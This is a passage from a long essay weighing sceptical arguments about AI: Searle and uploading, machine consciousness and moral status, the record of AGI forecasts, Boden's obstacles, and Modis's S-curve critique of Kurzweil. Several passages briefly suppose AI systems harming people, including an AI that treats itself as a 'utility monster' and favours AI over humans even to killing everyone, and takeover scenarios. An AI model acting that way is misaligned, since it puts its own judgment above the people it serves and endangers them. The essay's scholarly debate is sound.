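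The computer scientist Jaron Lanier used a similar observation to argue that talk of AI takeover is a distraction. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, he imagines cheap 3-D printed drones that fly around killing people. He says it makes no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a computer program sends them out, so society should concentrate on controlling the drones. The victims die in each case, but the sender matters to anyone trying to prevent the killing, because the threat of prison may deter a teenager and a program that can plan may find another weapon when the drones are gone. Even then, the program's ability to plan is what matters, and its lack of a mind would affect only who is to blame. If a computer can't intend anything, it can't be guilty of anything, and the responsibility stays with the people who built and used it.

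### Uploading

Kurzweil's singularity, unlike Good's, includes a promise that we could live on as software. A woman might, for example, pay a company to scan her brain, destroying it in the process, and run the resulting program on a computer. If the engineers make no mistakes, then when her husband asks how she is, the program produces the reply she would have given, that she feels fine and is glad she did it.

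If Searle is right, the woman died in the scanner and the program her husband talks to is not conscious. He could not find this out by asking, because the program would give the same answers either way. The right behaviour is enough for proving theorems or flying aeroplanes, but she paid to go on having experiences, so a program that only behaves as she did is no use to her.

Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and making one matters here. In 2014 he illustrated it with hearts, in a passage that *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* quotes at length. Computer models of the heart pump no blood, but they helped engineers build artificial hearts, which do pump blood and need no muscle tissue to do it.

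So he would rule out moving into software but not into some other kind of artificial brain. However, Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication, pointed out in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that an artificial heart duplicates a natural one only in certain respects. He asked whether it could skip a beat in a moment of terror. A heart patient can live with such losses because she needs a pump, and her doctors can measure how well it pumps. The woman in the scanner can take less comfort from an artificial brain, because she needs it to be conscious and nobody has an instrument for measuring that.

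Chalmers would be more hopeful about her prospects. He holds that a system which duplicates our internal computational structure, as well as our outputs, will also duplicate consciousness and understanding. If he is right, the program is conscious. Chalmers treats whether it is the same person as a separate question, and Kurzweil's backup copies show why. If the company starts two copies, they will have different experiences from then on, and it is hard to see how both could be the one woman who walked in. Searle's argument has no bearing on this problem, so people could fail to survive uploading even if he is wrong about computers.

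Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion also includes uploading, since simulating a brain is one possible route to human-level AI. For that purpose, the simulation only has to behave like the original. A thousand simulated copies of a good engineer could spend years designing better processors without being conscious. Uploading might therefore help bring about the singularity while killing everyone who underwent it in the hope of living to see it.

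### The moral standing of machines

Consciousness also matters to how we should treat the machines themselves. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that philosophers widely regard it as sufficient for moral status, meaning that a conscious being's interests count for their own sake. The paper also describes how the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, fearing an explosion of artificial suffering, called in 2021 for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. If Searle is right, computers need no protection from such suffering, and we can switch them off or delete them without harming them. Metzinger's concern would still apply to an artificial brain with the causal powers that Searle thought necessary. People may also find it hard to act on this distinction because, as O'Gorman observed in 2014, we often treat computers as though they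 had beliefs and desires.

If computers can never be conscious, as Searle holds, the computer takeover he dismissed would be an even worse disaster. A commenter discussing *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause* on the Effective Altruism Forum considers a future full of AI systems that do not share our goals. That future might still be wonderful for the systems if they are conscious, but otherwise it is a "dead future", with machines at work everywhere and nobody to benefit.

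*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) presents the absence of consciousness as a safety measure. An AI that believed itself conscious, or a company that believed this of its AI, might conclude that the machine was a "utility monster", a being whose welfare matters so much that everyone else is morally required to give way. Either might then favour AI over people in every case, even if that meant killing everyone. The paper proposes building systems that are provably not conscious and have good reason to believe it, which would remove this motive, although people could still misuse them. Searle's argument is too controversial to serve as the proof. The proposal also assumes that an unconscious system's representation of itself can change its behaviour. If a belief about consciousness can do this, it is hard to see why a goal could not, and then Searle's distinction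 between real and apparent motives offers no protection.

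## The claim that AI cannot be forecast far ahead

A sceptic can accept that machines might think, or that machines without minds might transform the world, and still refuse to say whether either will happen by 2060. This refusal is central to what Fisher and Severini call strong scepticism, but their definition covers three claims that need different evidence. The first is that no forecasting method works that far ahead. The second is that the obstacles facing AI are so serious that guessing what lies beyond them is pointless. The third is that nearer questions should come first, whether or not the distant ones have answers.

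These arguments all differ from Vinge's idea of a wall across the future. He thought we couldn't see past the wall, but he was fairly confident about when we would reach it. Strong sceptics doubt that he could know the date.

### Why the methods might fail

One argument against the methods used to forecast AI is that the task lacks some of the conditions in which experts forecast well. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on earlier research which found that an expert's performance depends mainly on the nature of the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a prediction of rain for tomorrow was right, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2060 gets no such quick correction, and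 the event will happen only once.

Armstrong and his co-authors also distinguish grind from insight. Some goals can be reached with hard work and money, and project managers are often good at estimating how long these will take. Other goals need an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers, since the nineteenth century, but nobody can tell from their efforts when a proof will come. If AGI needs several ideas of that kind, forecasts of its date deserve very little confidence. Hardware trends leave the same uncertainty, because a forecaster can use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to work out when computers will reach a certain power, but it is only her opinion that this much power will be enough.

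Even so, "no method" is too sweeping. In 1999 Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Investigations that Kurzweil himself commissioned had given him a higher score, 102 out of 108. People can evidently make useful predictions about technology ten years ahead. But Kurzweil was mostly extending existing trends in computing, so his score is weaker evidence about forecasts of something nobody has built.

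### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The record for human-level AI itself is much worse. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for predictions about AI on behalf of MIRI and found 257 from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed these in 2012, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he always chose a date the author had given or the midpoint of a range, which took some judgement when the author had written something like "during this century". He included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by.

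The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging over six decades. More than a third of the predictions were for AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come.

Bostrom, whom MIRI quotes, suggested that twenty years is a popular answer because it is near enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for a string of breakthroughs. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to her reputation. The career explanation doesn't fit the data very well, because it implies that older forecasters should give shorter times. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes an edited version of the same collection, reports almost no correlation between age and predicted time (r = −0.017).

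The clustering doesn't prove that everybody was guessing, because a consistent forecaster could produce it too. She might think that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or almost exactly one half, so her median date is 20 years away. If AGI still hasn't arrived in ten years, her median date will again be 20 years away. Her forecasts are consistent, but she will have learned nothing in those ten years about how close AGI is.

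Armstrong and Sotala wrongly reported that experts' and non-experts' predictions were indistinguishable. The 2014 paper repeated this claim, giving standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the conclusion to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed, explaining that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding of the data he had coded. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available.

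In the edited data, AI Impacts found that researchers who work on AGI seem more optimistic than other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show that either group is accurate, since people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

People who publish predictions also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The difference may go back to the early days of the field. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares six early public statements with AI researcher Donald Michie's survey of 63 people, who were apparently more pessimistic. The comparison is rough, because Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years. But it suggests that the famous failed predictions came from an unusually hopeful minority and are a poor guide to what the whole field believed. The 95 predictions are also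 a small share of those published. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, of varying quality.

### From "nobody knows" to "not soon"

In a blog post that MIRI quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the 95 predictions to argue against Bostrom's warnings. He concluded from them that "no one knows, they just guess". He told everybody to relax, because we would have to be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

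Sotala replied in a comment on the post. He found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently placed human-level AI too far away to worry about. Sotala concluded from his own data that it might come soon or might take a very long time, and that nobody should be very confident either way.

In a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Bostrom thought the researchers were too sure it would come by the later dates, and that the chance of still having no such AI in 2075, or even in 2100, was more than 10%. He widened the range at the late end because so little was known. Ignorance is an equally good reason to widen it at the early end, so anyone who widens only the late end is claiming to know something about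 the timing.

MIRI compares forecasting AI with forecasting flight. In 1850 a well-informed person could look back on a long series of failed flying machines and reasonably doubt that anyone would succeed within sixty years. But she would have been wrong to conclude that success was centuries away, because she didn't know what the solution would involve. MIRI admits that we might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

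Sotala is right about Brooks, but widening a range in both directions doesn't make an early arrival as likely as a late one. Someone who spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years gives it only a 3% chance of coming in the next thirty. A sceptic could therefore be entirely ignorant of the date and still think an early one improbable. But the 3% depends on the choice of a thousand years. With a range of one century it would be 30%, and ignorance of the date is no reason to choose one range over the other.

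Brooks also had a better argument than an appeal to ignorance. People have had winged aircraft for over a century, but only recently could engineers make one land on a branch as a bird does. They needed to understand the equations of stalling flight, and faster computers alone would not have been enough. MIRI accepts this as a reason not to predict the date of AGI from a graph of computing power. But Brooks's example doesn't show how long it will take to gain the missing understanding.

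### Boden's obstacles

A sceptic who concludes "not soon" has to name an obstacle and argue that it will remain. That is a respectable argument, but it is a forecast. Similarly, a driver who says it is pointless to ask when the bus will come because a landslide has blocked the road is predicting that nobody will clear the road for a long time.

Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) ends with a chapter on the singularity, much of it about obstacles that believers had overlooked. She summarised her view in an interview with Oxford University Press, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016). She called the singularity "nonsense". She thought AI could probably surpass human intelligence in principle, since there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain", but she expected that in practice it wouldn't even equal it, because the project was too difficult and too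 expensive.

Boden distrusted long-range thinking about technology, yet her "probably won't" about human-level AI is a long-range prediction with no end date. She was more careful about machine consciousness, saying that we can't tell whether a computer could be conscious because we don't understand consciousness. If she had been as cautious about human-level AI, she would have said that nobody knows. She went further because she thought she could see the obstacles, most of which look different ten years later.

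One obstacle was that AI was narrow. In 2016 Boden described it as many separate intelligences, each good at one kind of task. The pioneers had wanted a single system that combined vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control, and she thought the field was nowhere near it. This obstacle has shrunk a great deal, since one model can now write, program, interpret pictures and prove theorems. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which people can solve every environment. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. When the test came out in March, the best score was about 0.5%. The foundation does not claim that the model is AGI, and the test does not measure motor control.

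Boden also said that more computing power would not be enough without powerful ideas. In the book's first chapter, which appeared in Polish translation in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Boden, 2020), she explains that what matters in AI is the "virtual machine", the pattern of information processing that the software carries out. A faster computer helps little until somebody has designed a virtual machine worth running on it. She was right that the field needed ideas, and a very important one, the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. But researchers then made a lot of progress by training larger transformers on more data, so hardware mattered more than she suggested.

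Boden thought the indispensable idea for human-level AI was a complete theory of human psychology, and she was probably wrong. Nobody has such a theory in 2026, and machines have acquired most of the abilities on the pioneers' list without one. A defender of Boden could answer that truly human-level AI is still to come and will need the theory. That may be true, but it is harder to believe than it was in 2016.

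The expense has not stopped anyone so far. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were planning capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, though not all of that is for AI and the companies may never earn it back. Boden's claim that most researchers have given up on general intelligence and turned to specialised tasks is no longer true, at least at the largest laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

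Boden's account of emotions points to an obstacle that remains. She regarded emotions partly as a way of scheduling actions when goals conflict. Her example was MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid who has only two hands to feed several babies and keep them from falling into ditches. She thought most models of this kind were shallow. AI agents now work through long lists of subtasks, but they still need supervision. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours.

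Boden also said in The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* that robots won't take over, because they won't be intelligent enough and won't want to. But she added that, in solving the problems we set them, they might come up with "solutions which don't suit us". This concedes much of Russell's point that a machine can be dangerous without wanting to harm us.

None of this refutes her, since she said only "probably" and set no deadline. But anyone who stopped forecasting in 2016 because of her list would have been badly prepared for the next ten years.

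### How Dreyfus and Searle scored

Arguments from obstacles have sometimes produced very good predictions. Armstrong and colleagues graded several famous claims about AI as predictions, including some not meant that way. They began with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The group that wrote it included some of the best-qualified people in the world and expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal careful and well informed, but very wrong.

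Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, ridiculed the field of AI in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and compared its researchers to alchemists. He described a cycle in which early success leads to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He also said computers would struggle with ambiguity in language and with context. Armstrong and his co-authors called these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and thought he had been right for the right reasons.

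But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might already be near their limit, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages at least intelligibly. Dreyfus had identified real difficulties but did not foresee that researchers would find ways round them. Boden seems to have made a similar mistake fifty years later.

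Armstrong and his co-authors thought people in 1965 had good reasons to reject Dreyfus's paper, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Rejecting it would still have been wrong, so credentials were a poor guide to both Dreyfus and the experts. The computer scientists should have allowed that he might be right and watched to see whether the cycle continued.

Searle was harder to grade, because the Chinese Room sets no limit on what a program can do. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore took their predictions from the intuitions around the argument. They came up with these:

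1. Philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who give their programs' symbols labels such as "block" and "pick up", and take this for understanding, will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

They marked the first two predictions correct because the field had moved away from hand-written symbolic programs, and said it was too early to judge the third. The second mark is fair, but the first is generous, because a change of method doesn't show that philosophy helped to bring it about. The third prediction has not held up well since. The leading systems are loosely modelled on networks of neurons, but they run as software on ordinary digital chips, and Searle thought his argument applied to such networks too.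 He could reasonably disown all three predictions, since he was writing about understanding, not about which projects would succeed.

### Whether nearer questions should come first

In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on nanotechnology and human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that moral concern is scarce and that an imagined future can use up the concern that present developments need. He complained that writers on ethics start by saying that a technology would raise certain problems if it became possible, and soon treat the technology as on its way and the problems as urgent. Boden made a similar point in the 2016 interview, where she dismissed the singularity but said we should already be worrying about certain other dangers from AI.

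Nordmann's argument holds even if forecasting works quite well, because a true prediction can still be a distraction. MIRI answers that some distant problems need an early start. If AGI were 200 years away but safe AGI were 250 years away, the long wait would be little comfort. Nordmann could fairly ask what useful work anyone can do now on a machine that nobody can yet describe.

His argument also has a weakness, because he can't put AGI on the list of distant questions without at least a rough idea of when it will come. Few people would have objected to putting it there in 2007. When a large company plans to automate AI research within eighteen months, that classification is disputed, and a sceptic who wants to keep it has to explain why the plan will fail.

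### Who has to prove what

Sceptics can answer Sotala by arguing that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says that machines will transform human life within decades, because that would be a radical break with everything we have known. A critic doesn't need to offer a rival date and can simply point out that the reasons given are weak and that earlier predicted dates have passed without the event. Fisher and Severini support this reply, at least against transformationalists who claim certainty. They think that anyone who is absolutely sure has to rely on something closer to faith in technology than to science.

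The argument that AI cannot be forecast far ahead works well against Kurzweil's claim that the singularity will come in 2045. The 95 predictions give good reason to ask how he could know. But rejecting his claim as unproven does not show that it is false. Brooks and Boden made forecasts of their own, which need evidence just as Kurzweil's does. Brooks expected no AI cleverer than a lizard within thirty years, and Boden expected that AI would probably never match humans.

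It is also not obvious what counts as a break. A historian may see AGI as a huge departure from the last few thousand years, in which people have been the most intelligent things around. An engineer who has watched AI improve every year may think the break would come if the improvement stopped. Each can treat her own expectation as the default and ask the other for proof.

The burden of proof is also less useful for deciding what to do than for deciding what to believe. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall needs some estimate of how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do, not proof that the river will rise. A strong sceptic will say that no such estimate is worth having for AGI, and he may be right that the published ones are poor. But the town still has to decide, and if it builds nothing for lack of a reliable estimate, it is acting as though the risk were low.

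## Weak scepticism from growth curves: Modis against Kurzweil

Unlike Boden, the physicist Theodore Modis is willing to look far ahead, and he has published dates for turning points in history as late as 2515. He runs a forecasting consultancy, Growth Dynamics, and according to Fisher and Severini he has claimed that he has probably fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history. He argues that growth under competition always levels off, and that Kurzweil's singularity therefore cannot happen. Kurzweil took much of his historical data from Modis's articles, so they disagree largely about which curve fits the same data.

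### The logistic curve

One of Modis's examples is a population of rabbits in a fenced field. While there are few rabbits, they have plenty of grass and their number grows by the same percentage every month. As the field fills up, growth slows and then stops. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, states the general law: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. As an equation, this is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M), and its solution is the logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve:

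x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here x(t) is the number of rabbits at time t, and M is the ceiling, the largest number the field can support. The midpoint, t0, is the time when the population reaches half of M and is growing fastest. The constant k determines how steeply the curve rises, and e is 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms.

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to M × e^(k(t − t0)). This is the matching exponential, the curve the rabbits would follow if the field had no limit. If u stands for e^(k(t − t0)), the exponential is Mu and the logistic curve is Mu/(1 + u). The shortfall, as a fraction of the exponential, is u/(1 + u), which equals x/M, the fraction of the ceiling that the rabbits have reached. It is therefore 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the midpoint. In a field that holds 1,000 rabbits, the exponential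 gives 111 when there are really 100, and 1,000 when there are 500.

Modis expresses the same gap as a fraction of the S-curve's value, which gives 11.1% at a tenth of the ceiling and 100% at the midpoint. He thinks most people would notice a gap of 15% on his measure, which occurs at about 13% of the ceiling.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the matching exponential, a gap smaller than the error in most counts. Suppose one field can support 1,000 rabbits and another 10,000, and both start with the same few rabbits breeding at the same rate. When exponential growth would have produced 50 rabbits, the smaller field has about 48 and the larger about 50. An observer whose count may be off by 5% cannot tell which field she is looking at.

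This is because the early part of the curve depends on the ceiling M and the midpoint t0 only through the combination M × e^(−k × t0), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can produce the same early curve. If something doubles every year, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by one year, and a ceiling a thousand times higher delays it by only about ten. A forecaster like Modis may therefore be very wrong about the ceiling of a fast-growing technology and still be only a few years off about when it will slow down. This doesn't help in predicting how powerful the technology will become.

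Modis knows that ceilings estimated from the beginning of an S-curve can be wrong, and cites a simulation study he did with Alain Debecker in which the error was as much as 75% in either direction. His own work on world population suggests that the error can be much larger. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted a curve to twentieth-century population figures and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In 2012 he also fitted one to estimates going back to the time of Christ and got 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, nearly 200 times as many. He conceded that a forecast for 2700 was closer to fiction than to science.

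He has nevertheless tried to estimate how far Kurzweil's curves can still rise. Kurzweil says that many technologies are near the "knee" of an exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis rightly objects that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves whenever you change the vertical scale. He then estimates that the growth of world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip began to seem explosive at between 3% and 28% of their ceilings. He concludes that less than a hundredfold increase remains after the knee. On Kurzweil's curve, computers reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. Modis's estimate implies that they would level off below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expects 10⁵⁰ and more.

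This argument is weak because it depends on when people feel that growth has become explosive, which Modis himself calls subjective. For transistors, he also had to work out the ceiling from experts' opinions about when the growth would end. That ceiling is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of where ceilings usually are.

### Kurzweil's cascade

Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he argues that a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that this cascade of S-curves keeps overall growth exponential. He accepts that the cascade must also level off eventually, but he expects this to happen long after the singularity. Fisher and Severini report that, in a response printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil said he and Modis simply disagree about how long the levelling will take.

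Modis answers that the small S-curves in a cascade fit inside a larger "envelope" curve, which is also an S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the phases together trace a single large S.

Modis also thinks the lengths of the smaller curves show how near an envelope is to its ceiling. The curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards either end. He calculates that once they have shrunk to 30% of the greatest length, the envelope is about 87% complete. A labourer loading boxes at a computer factory might notice that the product names were changing three times as often as before, and infer that the technology was nearly exhausted. Modis applied this method to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest, Vista lasted 57% as long, and he expected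 53% for Windows 7, so he predicted that this line of growth would end by the late 2020s.

Kurzweil doesn't think a cascade can rise for ever, so the envelope is not a good answer to him. Modis's examples also have obvious limits, since there are only so many stable elements to discover and so many Italian towns worth connecting, but nobody knows where the limit lies for machine intelligence. When products replace each other faster and faster, Kurzweil takes this as a sign of acceleration, whereas Modis's labourer takes it as a sign of exhaustion. To read it that way, the labourer must already know that the longest-lived product is behind him, which is much of what he was trying to find out.

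Modis also expects a ceiling because people may stop wanting more. Drivers no longer demand ever faster cars, and nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator. He thinks people will lose interest in extra computing power in the same way, long before it reaches 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This argument gives a possible cause for the levelling, which a fitted curve doesn't. But it is harder to say when people would have enough computing power. A car has one main use and its driver can only stand so much speed, while spare computing power can be used for other purposes, including running more copies of an AI system.

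### Forecasts of AIDS, energy and the internet

Modis's curves have sometimes been very accurate. In the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS threatened the survival of the species, he fitted an S-curve to American figures up to 1988. The curve was projected to level off in the late 1990s, with AIDS causing 2.3% of all deaths. Later figures followed it closely until about 1995, after which better medicines reduced the number of deaths.

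Modis did less well at forecasting energy use. A 1988 chart showed natural gas gradually replacing oil, but twenty years later the world was burning far more coal and less gas than the chart predicted. He described the gap between coal's actual use and its "naturally declining trajectory" as a source of pressure that environmentalists would probably express. This is a strange way to treat a failed forecast, because it assumes the curve was right and actual coal use was the deviation.

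Modis's best-known failed forecast concerns the internet. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the boom years were over, with 68% of Americans online, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere. He expected use in the United States to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising. They add that he had called his forecast notional and had warned that new data could change the curve.

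His own later figures showed that the boom had continued. In 2012 he put internet use at 67% in the European Union and 18% in the rest of the world, and he now expected the latter to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years. The blog post *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), by Asymco, fitted a logistic curve to worldwide figures. Internet use had reached 35% of the world's population at the end of 2012, and on this curve it would level off only from about 2030. Internet use seems to follow an S-curve, but Modis put the ceiling far too low. He made this mistake even though internet use has an obvious upper limit of 100%, and most technologies have no such obvious limit.

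Modis might answer that a second S-curve began after the first one had finished. In 2012 he predicted something like this, with about a decade of slow growth before the next surge. But that would make the first ceiling only a pause, which is what Kurzweil says about ceilings. If Modis can explain any growth beyond a ceiling by adding another curve, reaching a ceiling is no evidence that growth has ended.

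### Milestones of complexity

Modis's most ambitious forecasts concern change in general. In a 2002 paper he collected lists of the great turning points since the Big Bang, including lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and grouped the events into 28 milestones. The last, which he dated to 1995, was the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used the lists as evidence that change is accelerating. Modis complained that Kurzweil presented them as fifteen independent sources, when one consisted of Modis's own guesses and another came from a biology professor's class assignment.

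Modis turns dates into amounts of change by defining a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He treats all 28 milestones as equally important, so the change each one brings is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows. The industrial revolution came 123 years before modern physics, so its value is 1/123, or 0.008. DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy count as one milestone, which came 45 years before the internet, so its value is 1/45, or 0.022, nearly three times that of the industrial revolution.

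He then fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these values. The bell shape is the growth rate of a logistic curve, which rises to a peak at the midpoint and then falls. The two fits give very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
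| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Modis calculated that this fit implied a new milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later.

In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had failed to appear. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he reports that all five have now failed to appear. This is strong evidence against the exponential fit, but much weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil also denies that he is predicting infinite change. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compares the singularity to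 the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past. Still, he had used milestones of this kind to show that change was accelerating, so he ought to explain why the next few didn't arrive on time.

The logistic forecast was also wrong. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than he had forecast. The exponential fit had put the same milestone in 2009, fourteen years too early, so its error on that date was only slightly larger. It was far worse overall because it also predicted four more milestones by 2021.

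The logistic fit was wrong in a direction that should make Modis doubt his forecast. He had concluded that change peaked in the mid-1990s, but in his revised list the gaps between the last five milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, with the shortest gap last. The decline he expects therefore appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve.

Modis refitted the curve to 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire, and now expects the next one between 2050 and 2052 and another between 2085 and 2092. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) places AI at the end of the maximum. Modis suggests that the milestone around 2050 will combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and will bring less change than AI did. He calls the method a "heuristic indicator", not a precise measure. The method still makes his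 view testable, because another invention as important as the internet in the 2030s would count heavily against it.

The new curve fits the past closely, but this is only weak evidence for its forecasts. It has three adjustable constants, and Modis says that the forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards. A curve with three constants can usually pass close to six points that rise fairly steadily, whether or not a fall is coming.

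Those recent milestones are also the ones we are most likely to misjudge. In 2012 Modis wondered whether change had accelerated at all, since people remember recent events better than distant ones. A woman had told him that he should have included Facebook, and he asked whether anybody would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. In 2025 he answered his own doubt by saying that the most important events would be remembered. That is plausible for the printing press, but nobody can yet check it for AI, which shares a milestone with social media in his 2026 list.

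Modis also offers a physical reason to expect a decline. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe while the cream sits on top, complicated while it swirls, and easy to describe again once it has mixed in. He thinks the complexity of human society will rise and fall in the same way. But this physics applies to a closed system, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the evolving world as an open system. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the comparison gives no reason to think it will start falling this century.

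Modis also notes that world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, and suggests that new people add to complexity once they grow up. He admits that this doesn't prove a causal connection. If there is one, an intelligence explosion would weaken it, because machines would take over inventing.

### Big history

Some historians and scientists share Modis's interest in the very long run and practise "big history", which places human events in patterns that begin with the origin of the universe. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the milestones that Kurzweil and Modis had used, to see whether the singularity might mark the next great threshold in that history. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, which means treating a pattern in past events as a law.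 Fisher and Severini note that Snooks doesn't reject long-range modelling but wants a more dynamic model.

Chaisson (2012) measures complexity by the concentration of energy flow, which he can compare across stars, brains and machines without relying on lists of events. He accepts that change is accelerating, but thinks the coming singularity is no more significant than many earlier ones in cosmic history. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers a future in which growth continues more slowly, and expects people and organisations to benefit from the reduced stress.

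Fisher and Severini's objection to Modis applies to much of this work. An S-curve suits the growth of a rabbit population in a field because we know what limits it. Major events in human history depend on particular circumstances, so a forecaster who fits one curve to all of them assumes the regularity he set out to demonstrate.

### Looking for a ceiling in AI

AI progress can test Modis's and Kurzweil's forecasts faster than the history of the universe can, but only if the scores used to measure it have room to rise. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6%. The two scores are not perfectly comparable,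 because Epoch corrected the set between them, and it now has 43 problems instead of 50.

Scores like these must flatten near 100% because the exam has a maximum score. From now on the line will be flat whether AI gets much better at mathematics or never improves again, so a sceptic can't count it as evidence that AI is levelling off. Kurzweil can't count a harder exam as the next curve in his cascade either, because that curve has to come from a new technology.

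The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale with no top mark. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), 167 in September 2026. It rose by about 10 points a year over the first period and about 16 over the second. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. A logistic curve that is still getting steeper has not reached its midpoint, so the index showed no clear sign of levelling off by autumn 2026.

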